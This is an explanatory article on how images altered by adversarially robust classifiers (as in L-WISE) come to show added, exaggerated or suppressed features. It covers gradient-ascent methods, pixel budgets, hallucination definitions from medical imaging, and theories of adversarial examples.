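# Feature hallucination in adversarially perturbed images: how it arises and whether it misleads human viewers

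## How a classifier is used to alter an image

In the study of image classifiers, feature hallucination is the appearance in an altered photograph of something the camera never recorded, such as an extra animal or a marking that the real animal lacked. An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into categories. Researchers can also use one to alter a photograph, by adjusting the pixels until the classifier responds more strongly to a category they choose. Often this only strengthens what the photograph already showed, but occasionally it adds something new that people also see.

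The technique may be useful in teaching. In *L-WISE* (Logit-Weighted Image Selection and Enhancement), Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2024) altered pictures of moths, skin lesions and colon tissue to help novices learn to tell the categories apart. In an appendix, they pointed to an altered wildlife photograph in which an extra antelope seems to stand in the foreground. They left open whether such additions would mislead learners or teach them something useful. The answer depends largely on how far the procedure can change a picture and what guides the change.

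### Images, logits and gradients

A digital colour photograph is a grid of pixels, each holding three numbers, for red, green and blue. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) uses images 224 pixels high and 224 wide. L-WISE builds on its method. Each image consists of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, scaled to between 0 (none of that colour) and 1 (the most a screen can show). Ordinary image files record 256 levels for each number, so the smallest change a file can hold is 1/255, or about 0.004.

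Written out in a row, these numbers form a long list, *x*. A classifier turns the long list into a short one. ResNet-50, the network behind most of the experiments, produces 1,000 numbers after training on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. Each of the 1,000 numbers is a logit, the raw score for one category. A formula known as softmax then converts the logits $L_c$ into probabilities that add up to one:

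$$P_c = \frac{\exp L_c}{\sum_j \exp L_j}$$

Altering an image to raise a category's logit is different from altering it to raise the category's probability. The probability of "antelope" can rise because the antelope logit went up or because every other logit went down. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, chose logits for this reason when they generated pictures of what a network had learned about each category. They also tried probabilities, but the pictures were less striking.

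Simonyan and colleagues adjusted the image while keeping the network's internal weights fixed, the reverse of what happens in training. Both processes rely on the gradient. The gradient of a logit with respect to the image is another list of 150,528 numbers, one per pixel value. Each number gives the rate at which the logit would rise if that value increased slightly and the others stayed the same. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) explains that a large entry marks a pixel where a small change would most affect the prediction.

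Close to the source image (the unaltered photograph), the logit behaves almost like a straight-line function. Let *g* be the gradient and δ the perturbation, the set of changes added to the pixels. Then

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + g \cdot \delta$$

where $g \cdot \delta$ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. For a perturbation of fixed overall size, that sum is largest when δ is proportional to *g*. Hence the usual description of the gradient as the direction of steepest increase. A random perturbation does very little by comparison, since its positive and negative products mostly cancel. With 150,528 entries, a step along the gradient raises the logit by about √150,528, or 388, times the typical effect of a random step of equal length, as long as the straight-line approximation holds.

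### Adversarial perturbations and adversarial training

Researchers first noticed this sensitivity as a defect. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) looked for the smallest change *r* to an image *x* that would make a classifier *f* give a chosen wrong label *l*. They minimised $\|r\|_2$ subject to $f(x+r)=l$, keeping every pixel value of $x+r$ between 0 and 1. For every network and image they tried, they found an altered version that the network misclassified but a person could hardly tell from the original. They called these adversarial examples. All the photographs in one ordinary set were classified as "ostrich" after imperceptible changes. Many of the altered images also fooled other networks, including some trained on entirely separate data.

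Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed the defect to the sum of many small changes. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of *n* pixel values, with weights of average magnitude *m*. If every value shifts by a small amount ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, the score rises by ε*mn*. Each pixel changes by only ε, but the total change in the score grows with the number of pixels. Deep networks are more complicated than weighted sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave enough like them for the same method to work. The problem has persisted in newer designs. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) claims that it affects most convolutional networks, the family that includes ResNet-50.

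The main remedy is to put adversarial examples into the training. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with a network that reads handwritten digits, and its error rate on freshly made adversarial examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Random noise of the same size was no substitute: networks trained on noisy digits still got 86% to 90% of the adversarial ones wrong. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the idea its standard form as a contest between two optimisations:

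$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in S} \; \mathrm{Loss}(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big]$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights, *y* for the correct label and *S* for the set of allowed perturbations. The inner part finds the allowed perturbation of each training image that most increases the network's error. The outer part then adjusts the weights so that the network labels the perturbed image correctly. The two parts alternate throughout training.

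This training produces a robust classifier, one whose answer small perturbations seldom change. A classifier trained without perturbed images is called a standard classifier. Robustness is a matter of degree. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the best network of Mądry and colleagues was only 46% accurate under their strongest attack. Robust classifiers are also trained to resist perturbations only up to a chosen size. Gaziv and colleagues trained three robust versions of ResNet-50, against perturbations of size up to 1, 3 and 10 (on a scale explained below), and Talbot and colleagues followed them in using 3 for ImageNet. Networks could not learn finer distinctions, such as those between moth species, under perturbations that large, so Talbot and colleagues used 1 for those tasks.

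A robust classifier's output can therefore still be changed by perturbations larger than those it was trained to resist, and both groups used perturbations several times larger. The changes needed to alter a robust classifier's output tend to be ones a person can recognise, while a standard classifier's output can be altered by patterns that look like faint noise. This makes a robust classifier the natural choice of guide model, the classifier whose gradients determine the perturbation.

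### Projected gradient ascent

The gradient applies only to the image for which the computer calculated it. Once the image has changed enough, the best direction is different, so the procedure takes many short steps and recalculates the gradient after each. It starts with the source image and a perturbation of zero, then repeats the following cycle.

1. Feed the current image to the guide model and compute the gradient of the chosen score with respect to all 150,528 values.
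2. Stretch or shrink the gradient to a standard length, multiply it by a step size η, and add it to the perturbation.
3. Measure the perturbation's overall size. If it exceeds the limit, scale every entry down by the same factor until it fits.
4. Reset any pixel value below 0 to 0 and any above 1 to 1, so that the result is still a picture.

The size in the third step is the ℓ2 norm, written $\|\delta\|_2$: square each of the changes, add the squares, take the square root. It is ordinary straight-line distance, extended from three dimensions to 150,528. The upper limit is the pixel budget, ε. Scaling down is the "projection" that gives the method its name, and the course page *L2-ball* gives the rule:

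$$\mathrm{Proj}_\varepsilon(u) = u \;\text{ if } \|u\|_2 \le \varepsilon, \qquad \mathrm{Proj}_\varepsilon(u) = u\,\frac{\varepsilon}{\|u\|_2} \;\text{ otherwise}$$

This is the closest point to *u* that respects the budget. It keeps the pattern of the perturbation and reduces only its strength. With *J* for whatever score the procedure is meant to raise, the first three steps come down to one line:

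$$\delta_{k+1} = \mathrm{Proj}_\varepsilon\big(\delta_k + \eta\,\nabla_\delta J(x+\delta_k)\big)$$

The L-WISE appendix has a minus sign where this line has a plus. A minus would lower the score of the correct category, which is how Talbot and colleagues made a set of deliberately "disrupted" control images. The minus sign is almost certainly a mistake, because Gaziv and colleagues use a plus in the corresponding formula. They also adapted a public library called robustness, whose guide, *Input manipulation with pre-trained models*, shows that the code for one step adds the rescaled gradient to the image.

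The number of steps affects how much of its budget a perturbation uses. For ResNet-50, L-WISE takes 2ε steps (rounded up) of size 0.5, so a budget of 20 means forty steps. If each step has a length of exactly 0.5, as in the library's code, the perturbation reaches the limit of 20 only if all forty steps point in the same direction, which is unlikely because the gradient changes direction as the image changes. Gaziv and colleagues used from 200 steps of 0.02 for a budget of 0.1 up to 2,000 steps of 2 for a budget of 50. The combined lengths of these steps are 40 and 80 times the budgets, so the search can easily reach the limit and then keep adjusting the perturbation within it. A budget of 20 may therefore produce a somewhat smaller perturbation in L-WISE than in Gaziv and colleagues' study.

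### Three objectives

Everything so far leaves open which score to raise, and the answer decides what happens to the picture. Gaziv and colleagues used two objectives, both built on the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives a label:

$$\mathrm{CE}(x, y) = -\log P_y(x)$$

The loss is near zero when the classifier is confident of label *y* and grows as that confidence drains away. Disruption raises the loss for the true category, and so drives the image away from that category without prescribing a destination:

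$$\text{disruption:}\quad \max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon} \mathrm{CE}(x+\delta,\; y_{\text{true}})$$

Targeted modulation picks a different category *t*, perhaps "bird" for a photograph of a dog, and lowers the loss for it. In the code this is a change of label and a flipped sign:

$$\text{targeted modulation:}\quad \min_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon} \mathrm{CE}(x+\delta,\; t)$$

This method produces one disrupted version of each photograph and one targeted version for every category other than the photograph's own. Gaziv and colleagues used nine basic animal categories, so they made eight targeted versions of each source image.

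Talbot and colleagues wanted the opposite of disruption, a picture that is easier to recognise as what it already is. Their enhancement objective works directly on the logits. With "gt" for the ground-truth (true) category and |*C*| for the number of categories in play, it is

$$\text{enhancement:}\quad \max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon} \left( L_{\text{gt}}(x+\delta) - \frac{\alpha}{|C|-1} \sum_{c \neq \text{gt}} L_c(x+\delta) \right)$$

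The first term is the logit of the true category. The second is the average logit of its competitors, weighted by α. For the animal photographs, Talbot and colleagues set α to 0, which removes the second term, and raised the logit of the exact ImageNet category (such as "grasshopper", even though viewers only had to answer "insect"). They set α to 1 for the moths, skin lesions and colon tissue, where people had to learn unfamiliar categories. Only categories in the learning task count as competitors. The skin-lesion model distinguished seven types of lesion, but the task used four, so each type had three competitors with a weight of one third each.

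The value of α determines which features are worth adding. Suppose an alteration, such as a crisper wing outline, would raise the logits of all four moth species equally. When α is 0, the gain counts in full. When α is 1, the gain in the first term and the loss in the second cancel exactly, so using any of the budget on that alteration would not improve the result. The changes still worth making are those that separate one species from the others, including the removal of marks that suggest a competing species. A learner who has to tell four similar moths apart needs this kind of difference, though the features that separate the species for the classifier may not be the ones an entomologist would use.

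Cross-entropy is closer to the α = 1 objective than the formulas suggest. Write $g_c$ for the gradient of category *c*'s logit. Lowering the loss for category *t* moves the image in the direction

$$\sum_{c \neq t} P_c \,(g_t - g_c)$$

while the α = 1 objective, with the true category in the place of *t*, moves it along the plain average of the same differences. Cross-entropy thus works hardest against whichever competitor the classifier currently finds most likely, and as the classifier becomes certain of *t* the whole sum shrinks towards zero. Talbot and colleagues expected this to be a handicap for enhancement, where many photographs start out with a confident and correct classification, and a side experiment with 20 participants favoured the logit version.

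### The pixel budget in numbers

The largest possible distance between two images of this format is √150,528 ≈ 388, the distance from all black to all white, where each of the 150,528 values changes by 1. Gaziv and colleagues found that two randomly chosen ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. They also tested how much random change people tolerate, as described in the supplement to the paper's conference version, *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*. They added random noise, scaled to a given norm, to photographs and asked people to name the animal. Noise up to a norm of about 30 made next to no difference. The error rate was 13.4%, compared with 11.6% for clean photographs, a gap well within the measurement error.

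A budget of 20 looks modest on this scale, at 5% of the maximum and about 15% of the distance to an unrelated photograph. Spread evenly over the image, it changes each value by 20/388 ≈ 0.05, or about 13 of the 255 levels.

The procedure need not spread the change evenly across the image. If it confines the change to a patch of 56 × 56 pixels, which is a sixteenth of the image and has 9,408 values, a budget of 20 lets each value change by 20/√9,408 ≈ 0.21. That is 53 levels, or a fifth of the full range from black to white. It is four times the change possible when the budget is spread evenly over the whole image, because the norm grows with the square root of the number of values altered. At the extreme, the same budget lets 400 values change by the full range, enough to turn about 133 black pixels white.

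| Pixel budget | Where it occurs | Change per value, spread evenly | Change per value, in a 56 × 56 patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Adversarial training on ImageNet | 0.008 (2 levels) | 0.03 (8 levels) |
| 8 | Strongest enhancement in L-WISE's main learning experiments | 0.02 (5 levels) | 0.08 (21 levels) |
| 20 | Strongest enhancement of L-WISE's animal photographs | 0.05 (13 levels) | 0.21 (53 levels) |
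| 30 | Upper end of the range where random noise does no harm | 0.08 (20 levels) | 0.31 (79 levels) |

A shift of 53 levels across a patch that size is easy to see and more than enough to draw the outline and shading of an animal. A perturbation can therefore have a small norm and still draw a visible object. The early adversarial perturbations had smaller norms and were less visible. The "ostrich" perturbations of Szegedy and colleagues had an average distortion of 0.0065 per value, which over 150,528 values would give a norm of about 2.5, an eighth of the budget for the animal photographs.

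Tolerance for random noise is also a poor guide here because the norm ignores how the changes are arranged. Randomly shuffling the entries of a perturbation leaves its norm the same but turns a shape into grain. People's indifference to grain at a norm of 30 therefore doesn't show that they would be indifferent to shapes at a norm of 20. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged a similar problem when they limited their attacks with a simple measure of pixel change and left better measures of perceived similarity to later research.

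Actual enhancements fall between the even spread and the single patch. Talbot and colleagues averaged the changes over their 2,400 animal photographs at a budget of 20 and found them concentrated towards the middle of the frame, where the animal usually is.

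## Hallucinated, exaggerated and suppressed features

An enhancement may strengthen a feature already in a photograph or add a new one, and knowing where the photograph changed is not enough to tell which. A dark band across an antelope's flank, for example, could be a real stripe made bolder or a stripe the procedure added. Talbot and colleagues discussed this distinction in a short appendix note. They began with the targeted modulations of Gaziv and colleagues, which make a photograph of one animal look like another. They wrote that the features introduced this way could be described as hallucinations, meaning that the model and the human viewer both perceive things that were never in "the camera's view". They then asked whether enhancement also adds new features that help people, or only makes existing ones easier to recognise.

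Talbot and colleagues answered that, subjectively, both seem to happen. They picked out examples by eye, and reported neither a count of each kind of change nor judgements from anyone outside the study. One clear example is enough to show that enhancement can add an object, but not how common this is or whether the additions helped make the animals easier to recognise.

### Three kinds of change

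The extra antelope appears in a figure that compares source images with versions enhanced at a budget of 10, half the largest budget used for the animal photographs. Talbot and colleagues put the word "antelope" in quotation marks, which is appropriate because the shape looks like an antelope but doesn't correspond to a real animal.

The effect is milder in the moth pictures. *Idaea biselata*, one of the four species in the moth task, has a distinctive dot in the middle of each wing, and at a budget of 8 these existing dots come out larger. Talbot and colleagues thought that the irregular border and multiple colours of a melanoma, both signs that doctors look for, were also more pronounced after enhancement.

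Features can also fade. In another photograph from the antelope figure, several buffalo stand behind the antelope, and in the altered version some are blurred and others have nearly vanished. The objective for the animal photographs had no term for lowering the logits of competing categories, so the procedure did not target the buffalo directly. Presumably it faded them because doing so raised the guide model's antelope logit.

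The difference between these cases lies in how strong a feature is before and after. Take a dark dot at a given place on a wing. Let *a* be its strength in the source image, measured perhaps as how much darker it is than the wing around it, and let *a*′ be its strength in the altered image. Let *v* be the weakest strength that a viewer with time to look would notice. Then the dot is

$$\text{hallucinated if } a = 0 \text{ and } a' \ge v, \qquad \text{exaggerated if } 0 < a < a', \qquad \text{suppressed if } 0 \le a' < a$$

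Hallucination and exaggeration concern class-relevant features, the visible properties that count as evidence for a category. A feature counts as evidence here if it moves the guide model's logit or a person's judgement towards the category, whether or not it should. Anything in the picture can be suppressed, including things unrelated to the category.

A single alteration can fit two of these categories. Talbot (2026), in *Emulating and Enhancing Human Visual Perception and Learning with Image-Computable Models*, a doctoral thesis by the first author of L-WISE, shows microscope images of prostate tissue enhanced over forty steps at a budget of 20. In one image, the enhancement suppressed epithelial cells, which line the glands, and hallucinated in their place a structure resembling a corpus amylaceum (a small rounded deposit that forms in prostate glands). In others, it created or reshaped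 lumina, the hollow spaces inside glands. Talbot distinguishes amplifying existing features (exaggeration) from constructing new ones (hallucination). The thesis uses enhanced images to train pathology residents, and Talbot wanted only amplification because the images were meant to direct the residents' attention to diagnostic features already in the tissue.

### What the viewer gets right

The extra antelope is not a hallucination in the clinical sense, which means perceiving something without an external cause, because its outline is in the image file. A viewer who reports two antelope-like shapes in the altered photograph has seen it correctly. The viewer would be mistaken only if they concluded that two antelopes stood in front of the camera.

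The appendix therefore puts the error in the wrong place by defining hallucination in terms of "perceptions". It is better to treat hallucination as a property of the altered image compared with the source image. A viewer is still needed, but only to establish that the feature is visible. Without that condition, the imperceptible changes that led classifiers to label ordinary photographs "ostrich" would count as hallucinated ostriches.

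The part of the definition that concerns the model matters less. A guide model's response explains why the procedure added a feature, but a shape that left every logit unchanged could mislead a learner just as easily.

Visibility also depends on how long people look. In the animal experiment, Talbot and colleagues showed each image for 17 milliseconds, so many participants may have missed an extra antelope that is obvious on the printed page. People learning the moths and skin lesions had up to ten seconds per image. The threshold *v* above applies to a viewer with time to look, so a feature can count as hallucinated even if participants in a particular experiment had no chance to notice it.

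### True of the image and true of the category

Calling a feature hallucinated suggests that it is false, but it could be false of the particular source image or of the category, such as antelopes or melanomas in general. A feature can be true of both, only one, or neither.

| | A real sign of the category | Not a sign of the category |
|---|---|---|
| **In the source image** | The dot on the wing of *Idaea biselata* | Pale skin around a melanoma, in a photograph of a pale patient |
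| **Not in the source image** | The extra antelope | Pale skin around a melanoma, in an altered photograph of a dark-skinned patient |

Talbot and colleagues raised a concern about the skin photographs they used, which mostly show pale skin. A guide model trained on them might treat pale skin as part of what a melanoma looks like. Pale skin would then be a spurious cue, a property that occurs with the category in the training data without being a sign of it. Raising the melanoma logit could therefore make a picture look more like melanoma on pale skin. This is a conjecture, and they did not present an altered image in which it had happened.

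The extra antelope misrepresents the photographed scene, but if its horns and proportions are right, it may still show accurately what antelopes look like. Such features could therefore both mislead learners about the image and teach them something useful about the category, two possibilities that Talbot and colleagues left open. Which one matters depends on what the viewer wants from the picture. A doctor reading a scan needs the truth about that patient. Someone learning to recognise moths needs to know what a species looks like, because they will never meet that particular moth again.

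Exaggerated features fit the table less neatly. The wing dots are in the source image and are a real sign of the species, so the altered image is correct to show dots, both for this moth and for its species. But it shows them larger than they are on this moth, and perhaps larger than on any moth of the species if the enlargement goes far enough.

Suppressing a feature can mislead viewers into thinking it was never there. The altered photograph gives the impression that no buffalo stood behind the antelope, which is false of the source image but implies nothing false about antelopes. Fading the dots on an *Idaea biselata* would be worse, because a viewer could form false beliefs about both the moth in the picture and its species.

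### Hard cases

A feature is hallucinated only if *a* = 0, meaning the source image contains no trace of it. This condition is hard to apply to real photographs because they contain random grain, which slightly resembles almost any feature.

Suppose a mark on a moth's wing is too faint to see in the source image, and enhancement makes it visible. The mark is new to the viewer, but whether it has a counterpart in the source image is a statistical question. If the mark covers 100 pixels and grain makes each pixel vary by about 5 of the 255 brightness levels, the average over the mark varies by about 5/√100 = 0.5 of a level. A mark 2 levels darker than its surroundings is then four times as strong as chance would typically produce, so it is really there and the enhancement exaggerated it. A mark half a level darker is no stronger than chance, and turning it into a visible dot amounts to inventing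 one. This calculation assumes that the grain varies independently from pixel to pixel and that someone checks only one spot. A search over the whole wing would turn up a few stronger marks by luck. In practice, then, *a* = 0 has to mean "no stronger than chance".

A second difficulty is that the answer changes with the level of description. For example, if the wing dot's radius grows from 3 pixels to 4, its area grows from about 28 pixels to about 50, so roughly 44% of the pixels in the larger dot used to be plain wing. At the level of pixels, the procedure has put dark colour where there was none, but at the level of parts it has enlarged an existing dot, which is how anyone would naturally describe the change.

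The levels matter more when one dot becomes two. The second dot is hallucinated at the level of parts, but nothing new has appeared at the level of the whole animal, because the picture still shows a moth with spotted wings. The same kind of error occurs in medical scans. In *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration*, Kc, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used a neural network to sharpen a low-resolution scan of the abdomen. The sharpened version showed two loops of bowel where the normal-resolution scan showed one continuous loop. The error changed a local shape and added no organ, but it would matter to a doctor concerned with the bowel. Kc and colleagues remark that it became evident only after a careful comparison with the normal-resolution scan. Streaks caused by a metal implant, by contrast, are recognisable as errors on sight.

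If enhancement turns a blurred dark patch on an antelope's head into an eye, the change is exaggeration at the level of pixels, because a patch already in the right place has become darker and sharper. At the level of the whole animal, the eye adds little information, since antelopes are known to have eyes. At the level between these, the eyelid and the glint on the pupil are hallucinated if the source image held no trace of them.

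An eye is a safe guess when restoring a blurred face, because nearly every face has eyes, but that does not make the other details reliable. In *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates*, Jin, Tian and colleagues (2026) show a blurred face to which a standard restoration program added part of a pair of glasses. Many faces have no glasses, so a blur that fits a face with or without glasses gives no reason to draw them.

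It makes most sense to use the level at which the categories differ, though no level is correct for every purpose. The moth species differ in their markings, so for a moth learner a second dot is a new feature. Someone who only has to answer "antelope" or "buffalo" is telling whole animals apart, so a slightly thicker horn counts as exaggeration at most.

#### The source image or the scene

The phrase "camera's view" is also ambiguous, because it could mean the scene in front of the lens or only what the photograph recorded. A second antelope might have stood in a shadow that came out uniformly black in the photograph, and enhancement might draw an antelope exactly there. That antelope would be hallucinated compared with the source image but true to the scene, and the appendix definition could support either answer.

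The source image is a better standard than the scene because the guide model had only the image to work with, so a match with the hidden animal would be luck. (If the shadow was not quite uniform, this becomes the case of the faint mark.) The source image can also still be checked, whereas the scene has usually gone.

The scene still matters in some cases. In one of Talbot's prostate images, the tissue appears to have torn, leaving a gap that someone might mistake for a lumen that indicates malignancy. The enhancement "repaired" the tear, suppressing a feature of the source image and filling the gap with invented tissue. The altered image may still be closer to the patient's body than the source image is, at least in showing tissue where there was tissue, although the texture is a guess. Talbot lists the repair among the biologically relevant enhancements, which is reasonable if the aim is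 to teach what normal prostate looks like.

When the procedure starts from random noise, there is no photograph and usually no scene to compare the result with. Applied literally, the definition would make every recognisable feature hallucinated, which is true but not useful. We can then only ask whether the result depicts the category correctly. Researchers who study image generators already use "hallucination" in roughly this sense. Jin and colleagues describe a hallucination in a picture generated from scratch as usually something implausible, such as distorted anatomy or an abnormal hand.

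### Definitions from medical imaging

Medical researchers have put more work into defining "hallucination", since a false structure in a scan can lead to a wrong diagnosis, but they have not agreed on a definition. *CHEM* (2025), a paper on hallucinations in image processing, found no consensus on how to detect or quantify them. In nuclear medicine, where images come from radioactive tracers in the body, *DREAM* (Xia, Bayerlein and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the published definitions and found several that contradict each other. Researchers disagree on whether removals count as well as additions, whether a hallucination must look realistic or can be dream-like, and whether conventional image-processing software can hallucinate or only AI can.

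Xia and colleagues define hallucinations narrowly, as AI-generated abnormalities or artefacts that look realistic but are false when compared with a reference scan. They class a real lesion that the software replaces with normal tissue as an ordinary error. Kc and colleagues, at the US Food and Drug Administration, divide hallucinations into additive ones (false structures put in) and subtractive ones (true structures taken out). *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (2026) also includes removals. Its formal definition compares a reference image with a version that differs in some detail, and one of its worked examples is a scan in which the software missed an anomaly.

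Kc and colleagues would therefore call the vanishing buffalo a hallucination, while Xia and colleagues would call it an error. Calling such features suppressed avoids this disagreement and is more informative, because viewers can learn quite different things from an added antelope and a faded buffalo.

#### Structure that the scanner did not supply

The most exact definition is that of Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues (2020), in *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction*. Many medical scanners do not record a picture directly. They record a list of measurements *g*, from which a program has to compute the picture θ:

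$$g = H\theta + n$$

Here *H* describes how the scanner turns a body into measurements, and *n* is noise. Operators often shorten the scan by taking fewer measurements than the image has pixels, so many different images fit the same data. The program chooses among them using a prior, a set of assumptions about what such images look like, which it may have learned from earlier scans.

Bhadra and colleagues split every picture into two parts. The measured part is what the data determine. The null part is what the scanner cannot detect, because changing it leaves the measurements as they were. A hallucination is false structure that comes from the prior, mainly in the null part. They map it as

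$$h = \mathbb{1}(\hat\theta_{\text{null}}) \odot (\hat\theta_{\text{null}} - \theta_{\text{null}})$$

where the hat marks the program's version, the symbol without a hat is the truth, and the first factor is 1 at each pixel where the program put something into the null part and 0 elsewhere. The sign ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel.

For example, suppose a two-pixel scanner measures only the sum of its pixels, and the true values are 6 and 2. The measured part is (4, 4), an even split of the total. The null part is (2, −2), which the scanner can't detect because it adds nothing to the sum. A program whose prior favours a brighter right-hand pixel might return (3, 5). This agrees with the measurement, but its null part is (−1, 1), so the hallucination map is (−3, 3). A program without a prior would return (4, 4), which is wrong by 2 at each pixel. Its hallucination map is still zero, because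 the program put nothing into the null part and the error is only blur.

Bhadra and colleagues applied the idea to simulated magnetic resonance scans with a third of the usual measurements. One program was a neural network trained on 2,500 images of adult brains. It did well on other adult brains but produced more false structure on scans of children with epilepsy, which also came from different machines. The researchers found another false structure in the output of all three programs they tested, but they did not count it as a hallucination because it was caused by noise in the measurements.

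Some parts of a picture affect the measurements so weakly that noise hides them. Bhadra and colleagues assign these to the null part when their effect falls below a chosen tolerance. Whether a feature counts as recorded or invented therefore depends on a threshold, as it did for the mark on the moth's wing.

Jin and colleagues define hallucination more in terms of what people see. They count content as hallucinated if the program has introduced or substantially amplified it, it looks like something meaningful rather than random noise, and it is unfaithful to the real subject in a way the measurements do not justify. Because amplification can be enough, some of what is called exaggeration here would qualify. They also separate visible artefacts, which a viewer can often spot from the output alone, from plausible details that a viewer can identify as false only by comparing them with the truth.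 This is close to the distinction between category and image. A convincing extra antelope would be a plausible detail, while an antelope with six legs would be a visible artefact.

#### What carries over to enhanced photographs

The mathematics of Bhadra and colleagues gives an odd result when applied to an enhanced photograph. If the source image is taken as the measurement, every pixel is already known. *H* does nothing at all, the null part is empty, and no gap remains for a prior to fill. Bhadra and colleagues have a second map for the measured part, which is the program's version minus the picture that the data alone support. Here that is

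$$(x + \delta) - x = \delta$$

The hallucination map is the perturbation itself, so it includes the extra antelope, the larger wing dots, the faded buffalo and any meaningless grain. Including them all is correct in a sense, since none of these changes came from the camera, but the map does not distinguish between them. To separate them, one has to ask whether a change looks like something, as Jin and colleagues do, and whether that thing has a counterpart in the source image.

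Reconstruction and enhancement also have different purposes. A reconstruction program has to guess because its data are incomplete, and any wrong guess is a failure. Enhancement starts with a complete picture and deliberately changes it to make the category easier to recognise, so an unfaithful detail is not necessarily a failure. Bhadra and colleagues suggest filtering the map to keep only the structures that could affect a particular task, and this refinement transfers well to enhancement. For someone learning to identify moths, the map would keep changes to the wing markings and could leave out changes to the leaf under the moth.

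Researchers studying an enhanced photograph have a great practical advantage because they can always compare it with the source image. In a clinic, the fully measured scan that would expose a hallucination is normally missing, which is why the program is needed. Learners usually see only the altered photograph, so they are in much the same position as the doctor with the two loops of bowel.

If enhancement is judged against the scene, it again looks more like reconstruction, because a photograph is an incomplete record of the scene. Before altering the photographs, Talbot and colleagues resized each one so that its shorter side was 224 pixels, then cropped it to the central square. Resizing may have removed the fine structure of a distant eye, and cropping may have removed an animal at the edge of the frame. An enhancement that draws an eyelid on the small image is then filling a gap in the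 record, much as a scanner's software does, and the eyelid could be checked against the full-size photograph.

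## How new features arise

A standard classifier and a robust one may both correctly label a photograph "antelope" while responding to different features in it. This is why a standard guide model produces only noise-like speckle, while a robust one can produce recognisable horns and legs. These sometimes appear on empty grass for a different reason, which has more to do with the objective.

### Robust and non-robust features

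Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, traced the speckle to patterns in the training data. They use "feature" for any number one can compute from an image, whether or not people could see what it measures. Suppose there are two categories, with labels *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, and each feature *f* has mean zero and variance one over the data. Then a feature is

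$$\text{useful if}\;\; \mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \text{robustly useful if}\;\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta}\, y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

where "inf" stands for the worst result that any allowed perturbation can produce. A non-robust feature is useful on unaltered images but fails the second test. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, writes the allowed perturbations as all those up to a size ε, which fits the idea of a pixel budget.

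A feature that is just a weighted sum of pixel values shows what makes the difference. Let *s* be the amount by which photographs typically differ along the feature's pattern of weights, measured on the same scale as the budget. Because the feature has variance one, its weights have an overall size of 1/*s*, and a perturbation of size ε can shift it by at most ε/*s*. Its usefulness therefore falls from ρ to

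$$\rho - \frac{\varepsilon}{s}$$

Suppose two features both have a usefulness of 0.4 and the budget is 3. If photographs differ by 20 along the first feature's pattern, its usefulness drops to 0.4 − 3/20 = 0.25. If they differ by only 0.5 along the second's, its usefulness drops to 0.4 − 3/0.5 = −5.6, so it points to the wrong category. Spread evenly over an image, a difference of 20 is about 13 brightness levels per value, while a difference of 0.5 is a third of a level, which nobody could see. In this simple case, the features that survive adversarial training are large enough to be visible.

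Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a standard classifier learns to rely on both robust and non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by building new training sets from CIFAR-10 photographs. For one set, they adjusted an unrelated photograph for each training image until it produced the same internal activations in a robust network as the training image. A new network trained in the ordinary way on these pictures was fairly robust. When they matched the activations of a standard network instead, the pictures still looked mostly like the unrelated photographs, and networks trained on them were accurate but barely robust.

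Ilyas and colleagues built another training set that looked entirely mislabelled to people. They gave each photograph a small perturbation that made a standard classifier assign it to a chosen category, then labelled it with that category. A picture of a dog, for example, might be labelled "cat". Networks trained on this set still did well on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. The perturbations must therefore carry real statistical information about the categories, even though no cat is visible in the dog picture. Ilyas and colleagues don't claim that all adversarial examples arise this way, and they cite a construction that does not depend on non-robust features.

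### Other explanations of the speckle

Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that adversarial examples arise from superposition, in which a network with *n* internal dimensions represents more than *n* features. This works if few features are active at once, but their directions then have to overlap, so activating one also slightly activates others. Suppose 50 unrelated features each overlap with "antelope" by 0.1. Raising each of them by 0.1 adds 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5 to the antelope feature, although no antelope part has changed. The perturbation looks like noise because it is a mixture of many small, unrelated changes.

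Gorton and Lewis studied small artificial networks that represented 100 features in 20 dimensions. They found that more superposition made the networks easier to attack, and that adversarial training reduced superposition. They could not control superposition in a real image classifier, but they showed that the internal activations of robust versions of ResNet-18 were easier to break down into separate features, which is indirect evidence that those networks have less superposition.

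*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) gives a geometric explanation. It considers all the images that a network assigns to a category with more than 90% confidence and estimates in how many directions they vary. For a standard ResNet-50, they vary in over 130,000 of the 150,528 possible directions, while natural photographs of a category vary in roughly 20. The set of images that the network confidently labels "antelope", for example, therefore extends in most directions of image space. Some of these images lie close to any given photograph, and almost all of them look like grain.

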